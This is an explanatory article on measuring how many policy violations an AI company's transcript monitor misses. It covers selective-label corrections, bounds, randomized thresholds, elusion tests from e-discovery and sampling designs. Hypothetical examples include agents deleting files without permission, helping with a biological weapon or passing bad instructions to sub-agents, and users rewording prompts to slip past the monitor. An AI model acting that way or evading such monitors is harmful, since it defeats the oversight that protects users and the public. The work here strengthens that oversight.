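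Real studies have had the same weakness. In a 2004 study, 435 women took their own swabs to be tested for human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. Doctors gave 122 of the women the definitive examination. The researchers found no missed cases among the women with negative tests, so the corrected sensitivity was 100%, and they concluded that the test was excellent. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%.

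A 2003 study of blood tests for prostate cancer reported a corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60. Nobody had found a cancer among the roughly 2,300 men with the lowest results. Cronin and Vickers roughly calculated that one cancer in that group would have lowered the AUC to about 0.78. The group probably had many more, since a separate trial that biopsied men regardless of their test results suggests that a group like this would have well over 100.

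The correction worked better in a 2002 study of a heart scan. Doctors had given the definitive test to 97 of the 6,745 patients with negative scans, and 32 of them had heart disease. The corrected sensitivity would have been 68% if the doctors had found 25 cases and 62% if they had found 40, so the estimate was much more stable, even though they had checked less than 2% of the negatives. To find 32 violations that a monitor missed, people would have to read about 80,000 random transcripts.

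### When someone had a reason to check

The heart study's estimate was stable but could still be wrong, because the Begg–Greenes correction assumes that verdicts are missing at random, meaning that the patients who got the definitive check are typical of everyone with the same test result. Doctors probably had reasons for sending those 97 patients for an invasive heart test despite a negative scan. If they had good reasons, such as severe chest pain, the other negative patients were healthier and the scan's true sensitivity was higher than the published estimate of 65%.

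A prostate screening study shows that the assumption can be reasonable for one group and poor for another. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound and a blood test. Any positive result led to an offer of a biopsy. Seventeen men with a positive result withdrew before the biopsy. They hadn't known their results and resembled the men who stayed, so withdrawing probably had little to do with having cancer.

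Only one of the 221 men with three negative results had a biopsy, and he had it because separate software had found a suspicious area on his MRI scan. The correction uses his result to represent the other 220, so it estimates that all of them had cancer if he did and that none did if he didn't. He presumably didn't have cancer, since the correction barely changed the tests' sensitivity. But one man's result can't establish how many of the others had cancer, and he represented them poorly because the reason for his biopsy didn't apply to them. Day and colleagues pass on the advice to give the definitive check to a random sample of people with negative results.

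When an AI company reads an unflagged transcript, it often has a reason, such as a user's complaint or an employee's suspicion. Suppose reviewers read 50 unflagged transcripts because of complaints and find violations in 10. The correction would apply this 20% rate to all 998,000 unflagged transcripts, giving 199,600 misses and a recall of 0.3% instead of 60%.

Selective checking can also make a monitor's recall look too high. If reviewers may read unflagged transcripts only from customers who agree to share their data, the sample will probably exclude people seeking weapon instructions. A violation rate of 0.01% in the shared transcripts, applied to all unflagged transcripts, would imply about 100 misses and a recall of 86%.

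Recording why someone read each transcript solves only part of the problem. The company could separate the 50 transcripts that drew complaints from the other 997,950, and count the 10 violations as known misses. It would then no longer apply the 20% rate to transcripts without complaints. But reviewers have read none of those, so the company still couldn't estimate their violation rate.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes selective labels as a missing-data problem and lists more flexible corrections that also assume data are missing at random. One is inverse probability weighting. If a transcript had a 1 in 500 chance of review, a violation found in it counts as 500 violations. Another combines these weights with a model that predicts the missing verdicts, so the estimate is accurate in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are right. These methods can adjust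 for many recorded facts at once, such as the score, the customer and the type of task, but not for a suspicion that nobody wrote down. Weighting also can't make up for transcripts that had no chance of review.

#### Checks that reverse the pattern

Unrecorded reasons can even make a score appear to predict the opposite of what it predicts. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* trained three AI models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test. The models predicted fairly well which of these patients would soon need a procedure to restore blood flow, with AUCs from 0.740 to 0.770.

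The researchers then applied the models to patients who had not had the invasive test. Nobody knew which of them had blocked arteries, so the researchers counted serious heart problems and deaths over the next 30 days. The AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing.

Using a different outcome could explain part of the fall, but the researchers give a plausible mechanism for the rest. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. A patient with a normal ECG will usually have the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to have hidden disease, and the models learn to assign high risk to normal-looking ECGs. In simulations, reweighting patients by their ECGs didn't prevent this. Reweighting by the true chance of being tested did, but calculating that chance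 required the information that had worried the doctors.

The same could happen if employees read low-scoring transcripts only after hearing something alarming from another source. Low scores would then seem to indicate danger among the transcripts people had read, and retraining the monitor on those verdicts could make the monitor worse.

### Modelling the unrecorded reasons

Economists have tried to correct for unrecorded reasons by modelling them. In a well-known case, researchers can observe wages only for women who have jobs. Women who expect low pay may choose not to work, for reasons that don't appear in the data, so employed women are not typical of all women. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats this as the bias that arises when a regression leaves out a relevant variable. That variable is the average strength of the unrecorded reasons among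 the people selected, and researchers can add it to the regression if they can estimate it.

For a monitor, suppose employees choose some unflagged transcripts to read and rate each one's severity. The two-stage method that Heckman proposed would then work like this:

1. Use the records to estimate the chance p that an employee reads each transcript.
2. Convert p into a number λ, the average strength of the unrecorded reasons among transcripts that employees read when the chance was p. If these reasons follow a bell curve, λ is 0.80 when p is 50%, 2.67 when p is 1% and zero when employees read everything.
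3. Add λ to the regression that predicts severity. Its coefficient measures how closely the employees' unrecorded reasons track severity, and setting λ to zero predicts the severity of transcripts in general.

The method works much better if something affects which transcripts employees read but not how severe those transcripts are. Without such a factor, λ depends on the same records that predict severity, and only the assumed bell curve separates λ's effect from the effect of those records.

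Staffing might be this factor. Suppose that on busy days employees read 200 unflagged transcripts and find 10 violations, and on quiet days they read 1,000 and find 20. The violation rate among the transcripts they read falls from 5% to 2% as they read more, which suggests they were choosing the most suspicious transcripts first. The model uses this fall to estimate the rate they would find if they read every unflagged transcript.

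This requires transcripts to be equally severe on quiet and busy days, which may be false if reviewers are busy because of an attack. A company could avoid this assumption by randomly choosing each morning how many hours employees spend on unflagged transcripts. It would still have to extrapolate from reading perhaps 1% of the transcripts to reading all of them, and the result would depend on the bell curve's tails. Earlier in the running example, two standard curves that fitted the flagged verdicts about equally well gave estimates of 300 and 600 misses. Heckman's model would have the same problem and also requires an assumption about the employees' suspicions.

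### Bounds instead of a single estimate

A company that can't justify such a model can still state how different the unread transcripts might be from the read ones and calculate a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops this approach for several measures of accuracy, including recall. Researchers choose how much the rate may differ between cases with and without labels, once the recorded facts are taken into account. Assuming no difference gives a single answer, while assuming nothing about the difference gives the widest possible range.

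Suppose employees read 5,000 unflagged transcripts that looked suspicious and find 20 violations, a rate of 0.4%. The rate among the other 993,000 unflagged transcripts is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much.

| Assumed violation rate in the unread transcripts | Misses | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 20–993,020 | 0.06–97% |
| Between 1/20 and 1/2 of 0.4% | 219–2,006 | 23–73% |
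| Between 1/20 and 1/5 of 0.4% | 219–814 | 42–73% |
| Exactly 0.4% (missing at random) | 3,992 | 13% |

The missing-at-random estimate is the most precise and the furthest from the true recall of 60%. The ranges in the middle rows include the true recall, but only because the assumed limits happen to be right. The company can't tell from the 20 violations whether the unread transcripts are twice or 20 times as safe.

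The calculation can test a claim that recall is at least 50%. Recall that high would allow at most 600 misses, or a rate of at most 0.058% in the unread transcripts. To defend the claim, the company would have to argue that the transcripts its employees chose were about seven times as likely to contain a violation as the ones they left. People who know how the employees choose transcripts can then debate that figure. Similarly, Rambachan and colleagues use loan applications to an Australian bank to calculate how strong the unrecorded reasons for approving loans would have to be to overturn the finding that a credit score is more accurate for people with higher incomes.

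Rambachan and colleagues also consider proxies, outcomes researchers can observe for everyone. For example, someone who didn't get a mortgage may still have defaulted on a credit card. They assume that the proxy matches the true outcome equally often for people with and without labels.

This assumption would fail badly for a monitor because violations are much more common in flagged transcripts. Suppose users complain about 10% of violations and nothing else. Using complaints as labels would then misclassify 540 of the 2,000 flagged transcripts, or 27%. Assuming the same error rate for unflagged transcripts would imply about 269,000 misses. It would be more sensible to assume that users complain about the same share of violations in both groups. Forty complaints about unflagged transcripts would then imply 400 misses, though users may be less likely to notice violations that the monitor also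 missed.

Another way to fill in the missing labels is to trust past decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that when experts almost never select a certain kind of case, researchers can assume the experts were right and label those cases as negative. They tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The assumption may be reasonable when the people deciding are experts, though the researchers plan to study cases where experts share a misconception. A company that trusted its monitor's decisions in the same way would be assuming that the monitor missed nothing.

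#### Comparisons that hold whatever the missing labels are

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, in a draft dated October 2026, shows that we can sometimes be sure a new algorithm makes fewer errors than an existing one without assuming anything about the missing labels. The worst case for the new algorithm is that every missing label agrees with the existing algorithm's decision. If the new algorithm makes fewer errors even then, it makes fewer errors whatever the missing labels are.

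Suppose a new monitor flags 580 of the 600 violations that the old one caught but only 400 of its 1,400 false alarms. It also flags 500 transcripts that the old monitor didn't. In the worst case, those 500 are all innocent. The new monitor then adds 500 false alarms, avoids 1,000 of the old monitor's and misses 20 violations that the old one caught, so it makes 480 fewer errors than the old monitor. If some of the 500 are violations, it does better still.

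The paper's formal results require some labels of both kinds for every type of case, so they don't cover a fixed threshold, but this comparison doesn't rely on them. The comparison's main weakness is that it counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. A company that cares mostly about misses has learned only that the new monitor might miss anywhere from 480 fewer violations than the old one to 20 more.

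### Different decision-makers and varied thresholds

Assumptions about the missing labels matter less if different decision-makers would have checked different cases. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses this idea to compare algorithms with bail judges. We can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if a judge releases them. But some judges release many more defendants than others, and courts often assign cases more or less at random.

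The paper calls its method "contraction". Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a stricter one releases 80%. Researchers take the defendants whom the lenient judge released and have an algorithm detain the riskiest of them until only 80% of the original caseload is free. Because the lenient judge released all of these people, the researchers know how many of those still free failed to return to court, and can compare that number with the stricter judge's results. The method can't assess release rates above 90%, because nobody knows what the defendants the lenient judge detained would have done.

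A company with only one monitor can create similar variation by setting the threshold at random. Chen and colleagues give three conditions for using differences between decision-makers in this way, and a random threshold can satisfy all of them:

- The threshold has to change which transcripts get reviewed, which it does by design.
- It must be unrelated to whether a transcript contains a violation, which random assignment ensures.
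- It must affect the recorded verdict only by determining whether someone reviews the transcript. This could fail if reviewers know that a transcript came from the lower threshold and read it less carefully, so the company should hide this from them.

Suppose the company lowers the threshold for a random 10% of its 1,000,000 transcripts, so that the monitor also flags the 1% with the next-highest scores. Across all the traffic in the running example, this 1% contains 10,000 transcripts and 300 violations, so reviewers of the random 10% would read about 1,000 extra transcripts and find about 30 extra violations. Multiplying those 30 violations by ten gives an estimate of 300 between the two thresholds, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 190 to 410.

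This shows that the monitor's recall at its usual threshold is at most about 67% (600 out of 900 violations). The estimate doesn't depend on the shape of any curve. It is an upper limit because reviewers haven't read any transcripts below the lower threshold, where the monitor misses another 100 violations.

Under the lower threshold, reviewers find violations in 0.09% of all transcripts, while 98.8% go unread. By Chen and colleagues' bounds, the base rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.09% to 98.89%. With the usual threshold alone, the range is 0.06% to 99.86%. The extra reviews raise the lower limit by half but hardly change the upper limit.

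They also give a formula for an exact answer. With two thresholds, it is

base rate = difference in violations found / difference in transcripts flagged

where both differences are shares of all transcripts. In the example this is 0.03% / 1%, or 3%, compared with a true base rate of 0.1%. It would put the monitor's recall at 2%.

The formula goes wrong because it treats the transcripts between the thresholds as typical of all transcripts. It would be exact if whatever makes the threshold matter more for some transcripts were unrelated to whether they contain violations. But the monitor's score determines which transcripts lie between the thresholds and, if the monitor is useful, also predicts violations. Analysing each score separately would remove this error, but the formula would then give no estimate for scores that neither threshold flags.

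The exact method has practical problems too. Chen and colleagues tested their methods for training classifiers on 10,459 home loan applications with ten simulated loan officers. The version based on bounds predicted better than the one based on the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held. They suggest this is because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate.

#### When the threshold changes behaviour

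Varying the threshold can also change how users behave. If the company bans users whose violations it finds, users under the lower threshold will get caught sooner, and some may come back with wording that scores lower. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions that affect both which labels people see and how cases behave afterwards. In one of its examples, every model a company could deploy accepts the same kind of case, so the company never sees a label from the other kind, however often it updates its model. Retraining a monitor on its own flags carries the same risk, and varying the threshold a little may not remove it.

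A company could limit the first problem by assigning a threshold to each transcript instead of each user, and by keeping the thresholds secret. It would also have to repeat the exercise after updating its agent. *Beyond the Training Distribution* develops a method for evaluating a model in a new population where nobody has observed any outcomes, but the method has to correct for differences between the old and new populations as well as for selective labels. An updated agent might also commit new kinds of violation that the old verdicts don't cover.

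#### Reading transcripts at every score

An AI company has a big advantage over most of the fields that developed these methods, because it still has the unflagged transcripts and can read any of them, though reviewers will sometimes judge them wrongly. In bail decisions, by contrast, nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses the same problem in predicting neurological recovery, where doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. For uncertain cases, the study relies on experts' guesses about how patients would have recovered.

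The company could therefore drop the threshold to zero for a random one in 1,000 transcripts. Reviewers would then read about 1,000 extra transcripts per million, drawn from the whole range of scores. Because every transcript would have a known chance of review, the company would not have to assume Heckman's bell curve or guess how much safer the unread transcripts are. But those 1,000 transcripts would contain an average of only 0.4 misses, so reviewers would find none about two-thirds of the time.

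## How many unflagged outputs must be sampled

The most direct way to measure a monitor's misses is to read a simple random sample of what it didn't flag. Each unflagged transcript has the same chance of selection, and reviewers read every transcript selected. The share of sampled transcripts that contain violations estimates the false omission rate. Suppose reviewers read 50,000 of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts and find 20 violations, or 0.04%. The company would estimate that the monitor missed 0.0004 × 998,000, or about 400 violations. Reviewers have already confirmed 600 violations among the flagged transcripts, so the estimated miss rate is 400 / (400 + 600), or 40%.

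This estimate requires reviewers to read enough transcripts to find some violations, and to recognise the violations they read. The calculations below assume that they do recognise them. The estimate doesn't depend on the shape of a curve below the threshold or on anyone's reasons for checking a transcript.

A small sample tends to make recall look too high. If reviewers read only 1,000 unflagged transcripts, they will probably find no violations and estimate a recall of 100%. Over many such samples, the estimates would average about 78%, although the monitor's true recall is 60%. This happens even though the estimated number of misses is right on average, because the first violation found lowers the recall estimate far more than the second does.

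Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes a document search whose true recall is 25% but whose estimated recall averages 31%. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own search and report only the estimate have a perverse incentive to read fewer documents, because a smaller sample is less likely to turn up something they missed. A company can remove much of this incentive by also reporting an upper limit on the misses.

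### What a sample with no violations shows

If p is the false omission rate, a randomly drawn unflagged transcript contains no violation with probability 1 − p, and a random sample of n contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In the running example p is 0.0004, so a sample of 1,000 contains no violations about 67% of the time.

To find an upper limit on p after such a clean sample, we look for the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

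(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers check n randomly chosen unflagged outputs and find no problems, the 95% upper limit on the rate of problems among all unflagged outputs is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in 20 samples of that size would contain no problems. The 99% limit is about 4.6/n.

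A sample of 1,000 with no violations therefore means that the false omission rate is probably below 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean 2,994 misses, and a miss rate of 2,994 / 3,594, or 83%. Before the sample, the miss rate could have been as high as 99.94%, so the sample narrows the range, but the monitor could still be missing four violations in five.

Researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events doesn't prove a treatment is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies when reviewers find no violations in a sample of transcripts, because reviewers who skim will find fewer.

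### Showing that recall is at least 90%

Suppose the company wants to show that its monitor catches at least 90% of violations. With 600 caught, it can have missed at most 66, or 0.0067% of the unflagged transcripts. Reviewers would have to read about 45,000 random transcripts (3 / 0.000067) without finding a violation, which would take 2,250 hours at three minutes each.

More generally, to show a recall of at least r from a clean sample, the company needs about

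n = 3 × r / (1 − r) × unflagged outputs / violations caught

The last ratio explains why audits in other fields can be so much smaller. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* gives an example in which a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 300 of the excluded sentences and find none relevant, then read 500 of the selected ones and find 100 relevant. This is enough to show a recall of at least 85%. The filter has excluded 70,000 sentences and probably caught about 6,000 relevant ones, or about 12 excluded for every relevant one caught. The company's monitor has left 1,663 transcripts unflagged for every violation it caught.

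Even a monitor that meets the 90% target will usually fail this test. A monitor that missed 60 violations would have a recall of 91%, but a sample of 45,000 transcripts would have only about a 6% chance of containing none of them. The monitor would need a recall of nearly 98% to have an even chance of passing. The company can make the test fairer by planning to take a larger sample and allow a few violations in it. If it sampled 116,000 transcripts, it could allow three violations, and a monitor with a recall of 95% would pass about half the time.

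In the running example, the monitor's recall is only 60%, so the sample of 45,000 would contain about 18 violations. If it contained exactly 18, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from 49% to 72%. The test would fail, but the company would still learn that the monitor had missed its target by a wide margin.

Choosing which transcripts to read more cleverly cannot avoid most of this work. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* proves this by placing misses at random in the unflagged pool. Suppose there are 67, just enough to push recall below 90%. A reviewer who reads T transcripts has at least a 1 − 67T / 998,000 chance of seeing none of them, in which case the results are identical to those for a perfect monitor. Suppose an audit must have at most a 5% chance of approving a monitor with 67 or more misses and at least a 95% chance of approving a perfect one. Reviewers checking a perfect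 monitor must then read at least 13,000 unflagged transcripts on average, even if they choose each transcript based on what they have already read. A company could read fewer only by assuming something about where the misses are, such as that transcripts with very low scores are safe.

### Estimating the number of misses

Often the company will want to know roughly how many violations the monitor missed, not only whether it passed a test. The precision of this estimate depends mainly on how many violations reviewers find. If they find k, chance typically moves that count by about √k, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 / √k of the estimate. For a margin of 20%,

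k = (1.96 / 0.20)² ≈ 96

At a false omission rate of 0.04%, reviewers have to read about 240,000 transcripts to find 96 violations. Even at three minutes each, instead of the five assumed earlier, this would take 12,000 hours, or almost seven years for one person. The company would then know that the monitor missed about 320 to 480 violations and had a recall of 56% to 65%.

A rougher estimate requires far fewer transcripts, because halving the margin of error quadruples the sample needed. A margin of 50% requires finding about 15 violations, which takes about 38,000 transcripts. Sampling high-scoring transcripts more often than low-scoring ones can also reduce the number needed.

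The base rate has an even larger effect. The table below assumes a monitor with 60% recall and 30% precision throughout.

| Base rate | Misses per million transcripts | Clean sample to show recall of at least 90% | Sample to estimate misses within 20% | Reading time for that estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 40,000 | 360 | 1,800 | 90 hours |
| 1% | 4,000 | 4,400 | 23,000 | 1,200 hours |
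| 0.1% | 400 | 45,000 | 240,000 | 12,000 hours |
| 0.01% | 40 | 450,000 | 2,400,000 | 120,000 hours |

One reviewer could do the reading for the top row in a few weeks, while the bottom row would take more than 60 people a full year. These figures apply when the traffic is much larger than the sample. If the company cares only about one batch of a million transcripts, it can read somewhat fewer, because it has to estimate only the transcripts it hasn't read. For the bottom row, it would still have to read about 350,000 for the clean sample and 700,000 for the estimate, so it might as well read the whole batch.

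### The elusion test in litigation

Lawyers have used samples like these for years. After software selects documents for people to read, lawyers check a random sample of the rest. This check is called an elusion test because "elusion" is the e-discovery term for the false omission rate.

Lawyers have good reason to check what their searches missed. In a 1985 study, lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite this study as evidence that searchers overestimate their recall.

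Grossman and Cormack also criticize the elusion test. They write that by itself, elusion "conveys no useful information", because a review that finds nothing can still have a low elusion rate, as can a monitor that flags nothing. To judge a review, lawyers have to convert the rate into a number of missed documents and compare it with the number they found.

In a US dispute involving the company Deal Genius, the company had sampled almost 2,400 of the documents its searches left out and found two relevant ones, according to the law firm Sidley. That is an elusion rate of only 0.08%, but the pool held about 660,000 documents, so the special master (an official who supervised the exchange of documents) calculated that about 530 relevant ones remained. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two documents, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70 relevant documents to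 2,000.

The sample size in that case probably followed a convention. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate a percentage to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a monitor with a false omission rate of 0.04%, that margin is 50 times the rate itself. Grossman and Cormack find that practitioners often mistake the margin for 2% of the quantity they are estimating. In their hypothetical example, 2% of Canadians, or 760,000 people, believe the earth is flat. A margin of 2 percentage points is 2% of all Canadians, so it is as large as the estimate.

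*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples of this size may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. Even if reviewers found no problems in 2,400 sampled transcripts, the company's monitor could still have a miss rate of 68%.

#### Misses outside the discard pile

Elusion tests can also overstate recall because they sample only the documents that nobody read. If a reviewer opens a relevant document and wrongly marks it irrelevant, an elusion test won't find it. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from the e-discovery trade association ACEDS, describes a 2024 study by Grossman, Cormack and three others that compared elusion tests with samples drawn from every part of the review. In one comparison, estimated recall was 94% with the elusion test and 65% with the fuller sample. In another, it was 91% and 55%.

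The article's author has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests, and two of the study's authors had long recommended the fuller method. But arithmetic shows that the error inflates recall. In the pipeline described at the start, a second stage and the reviewers lose 87 of the 600 flagged violations, so people recognise only 513. A company that divided 513 by the sum of 513 and the monitor's 400 misses would leave the 87 out of the total and report a recall of 56%, when the end-to-end recall is 51%. Judges in two large US cases, over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and over insulin prices, have refused to let a company rely on an elusion test alone and have also required samples of the documents its reviewers had read.

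Some people still defend the test for collections with few relevant documents. In an example from another ACEDS article, reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. That may be precise enough for a lawsuit. The range is this narrow because the review had already found about 4,000 relevant documents and left only about 100,000 unread, or 25 for each one found.

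### Related transcripts

Transcripts from the same user or agent are often alike. A user who discovers wording that the monitor doesn't recognise may use it 20 times, and an agent may pass a bad instruction to many sub-agents. If the computer draws transcripts individually at random from the whole pool, the upper limit on misses in that pool is still valid, because the draw doesn't depend on who produced each transcript.

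The limit fails if reviewers instead read everything from a few randomly chosen users, which is tempting because they learn each user's context only once. Suppose 49,900 users have 20 unflagged transcripts each, and 20 of those users account for all 400 misses. Reviewers who read all 1,000 transcripts from 50 random users will find no violations 98% of the time, compared with 67% for 1,000 transcripts drawn individually. Sampling by user gives them only 50 independent checks, so the rule of three gives a limit of 3 / 50, or 6% of users, instead of 0.3% of transcripts.

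Transcripts from the same user are usually only partly alike. Statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of transcripts per user and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same user's transcripts. With 20 transcripts per user and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 transcripts give about as much information as 210 independent ones. But a company that has found no violations can't estimate ρ, so the safest choice is to use the number of users as the sample size.

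Clustering also makes it harder to predict future misses, no matter how the company draws its sample. If two users produced all of this month's 400 misses, next month's number could easily be zero or 1,000.

### Pooling several months

A company that can't read 45,000 transcripts at once might read 4,000 a month. After a year it would have read 48,000, and if none contained a violation, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 750 misses for the year. If the monitor caught 600 violations a month, or 7,200 in total, its recall over the year would be at least 90%.

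That figure is an average, however, and all 750 misses could have happened in December. If the company updated its agent on 1 December and the monitor tends to miss the new version's violations, December's recall could be as low as 600 / 1,350, or 44%, and would still be that low at the start of the new year. The year's sample provides little evidence about this because only 4,000 of its transcripts come from December.

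Pooling is reasonable while the monitor, the agent and the users' behaviour stay much the same. After a major update, the company should probably start a new count, but if updates are frequent it may never collect enough transcripts for a tight limit. Grossman and Cormack give an extreme example of relying on one period. If a survey asked 2,400 Canadians whether they had received a cancer diagnosis that day, probably none would say yes. This would suggest that fewer than 57,000 Canadians were diagnosed that day, but would provide no evidence about any later day.

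### Stopping when the result looks good

The rule of three assumes that the company decides in advance how many transcripts to read. Suppose the true false omission rate is 0.3%, so a sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts has a 5% chance of containing no misses. A company that draws up to ten such samples and reports the first one without a miss has a 40% chance of finding one. It would then present 0.3% as a 95% upper limit, even though its procedure produces such a sample far more than 5% of the time. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) discusses this bias in elusion tests that lawyers repeat until they pass.

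The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size in advance and count every transcript reviewers read. If the company wants to check its results along the way, it can divide the 5% risk of error among the checks. With five planned checks at 1% each, the limit after a clean result is 4.6/n instead of 3/n, so a clean sample has to be about 54% larger to give the same limit.

Reusing a sample after improving the monitor creates a similar problem. Suppose reviewers find 18 violations in their 45,000 transcripts, and engineers adjust the monitor until it flags all 18. If the adjustment helps only with those 18, the monitor still misses 382 of the 1,000 violations. But a second test on the same transcripts would find no violations among the unflagged ones, which would appear to show a recall of about 90%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits* therefore requires a fresh sample whenever people have used the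 old one to redesign a filter.

The company may also have to read more transcripts if it tests several thresholds and picks one that passes. Showing that at most 1% of unflagged outputs are violations takes 299 clean transcripts for one threshold, but 528 for each of ten thresholds if all ten results must hold together. The company can avoid this extra reading if it fixes the target in advance, starts with the threshold that flags the most transcripts, and then tests thresholds that flag progressively fewer until one fails. It keeps the last threshold that passed.

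### A single catastrophic event

Random sampling is poorly suited to finding violations so serious that even one matters. If exactly one of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts shows an agent helping someone build a biological weapon, a sample of 45,000 has a 4.5% chance of including it. A sample of 240,000, which would take 12,000 hours to read, has a 24% chance. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read 95% of the unflagged transcripts.

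A good overall estimate can hide this problem. The 18 violations in a sample of 45,000 might all be minor, such as an agent deleting a temporary file without permission. The company could then estimate the monitor's recall for violations in general, but its sample would contain no catastrophic ones, and by the rule of three there could still be up to 66 of them among the unflagged outputs.

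## Choosing which unflagged outputs to sample, and allowing for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers who read a simple random sample of unflagged transcripts spend most of their time on transcripts with very low scores. If the monitor works at all, transcripts that scored just below the threshold are much more likely to contain violations. A company can find more violations for the same effort by sampling more of these, as long as it corrects its estimate of missed violations for the uneven sampling.

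### Weighting by the chance of selection

The correction is inverse probability weighting, mentioned earlier, in which a violation counts for more the less likely reviewers were to read it. If πᵢ is the chance that transcript i had of entering the sample, then

estimated misses = sum of 1 / πᵢ over the violations that reviewers find

Survey statisticians often call this formula the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 paper. However, *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026) notes that the early papers took the basic formula for granted.

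The estimate is right on average because each missed violation adds 1 / πᵢ to it with probability πᵢ, and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore πᵢ × 1 / πᵢ = 1, and these averages add up to the true number of misses. If a company sets the sampling chances using inaccurate monitor scores, its estimate will be less precise but still unbiased.

Every transcript still needs some chance of selection, because the estimate always leaves out violations that can't be sampled. *TriDrive* (2026), a study of systems that monitor drivers, estimates recall with weights of this kind and warns that reweighting the sampled groups can't remove the bias from groups that were never sampled.

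### An example with three score bands

The unflagged transcripts in the running example fall into three score bands. The high band has 10,000 transcripts with 300 violations, the middle band has 100,000 transcripts with 100 violations, and the low band has 888,000 transcripts with no violations. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 random transcripts from each band and find as many violations as we would expect on average.

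| Band | Violations found | Each counts as | Estimated misses | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 60 | 5 | 300 | 240–370 |
| Middle | 2 | 50 | 100 | 10–360 |
| Low | 0 | 444 | 0 | 0–1,330 |

The estimates add up to 400, which is the correct total, with a standard error of about 78 misses. A simple random sample of 6,000 transcripts would contain only two or three violations and have a standard error of about 258. The company would have to read about 62,000 random transcripts to match the precision it gets from sampling 6,000 in bands.

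The result for the low band is much less reassuring. By the rule of three, 2,000 clean transcripts still allow up to about 1,330 misses among 888,000, which would put the monitor's recall at only 26%. The company measured the high band well partly by reading fewer transcripts from the low band. A simple random sample of 6,000 would have included about 5,300 from the low band, and if those were clean, the limit would have been about 500 misses.

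Sampling by score can even backfire if the monitor has a blind spot. Suppose all 400 misses are of a kind the monitor can't detect, so they are equally common at every score. Reading 2,000 transcripts from each band would then give a standard error of about 400, no better than a simple random sample of 2,500. About 45% of the time, reviewers would find no misses in the low band, and the company would then typically estimate a few dozen misses instead of 400.

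Sampling by score therefore gives a more precise estimate of the violations that scored just below the flagging threshold, but does little to measure those the monitor gave very low scores.

### Dividing the sample between groups

Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 for dividing a sample as precisely as possible. Each group's share should be proportional to

number of transcripts × √(p × (1 − p))

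where p is the group's violation rate. With 6,000 transcripts to read, the rule would assign about 2,100 to the high band, 3,900 to the middle band and none to the low band. Following it would be a mistake, because the company can't know that the low band is clean without reading any of it. If the violation rate there were just one in 100,000, or about nine misses in total, the rule would assign the low band 2,200 transcripts. An equal split is not far from the best choice in that case.

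How well an equal split works depends on where the mistakes are. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how well a language model finds paragraphs about wages in the Reserve Bank of Australia's notes of interviews with firms. Only about 7% of paragraphs get a high score for that topic, so a random sample of 600 would include about 42 of these. They simulated a population of 400,000 paragraphs and compared random samples of 600 with samples of 60 from each of ten score bands.

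Over 1,000 repetitions, both methods gave the right recall on average, but sampling by band cut the standard error from 0.034 to 0.014. The random sample would have had to be about six times as large to achieve the same reduction. (The paper labels these figures "variance", but a recall of 95% measured on 42 paragraphs has a standard error of almost exactly 0.034.) The model's scores were very informative in this simulation, since paragraphs with scores below 0.6 were rarely about wages.

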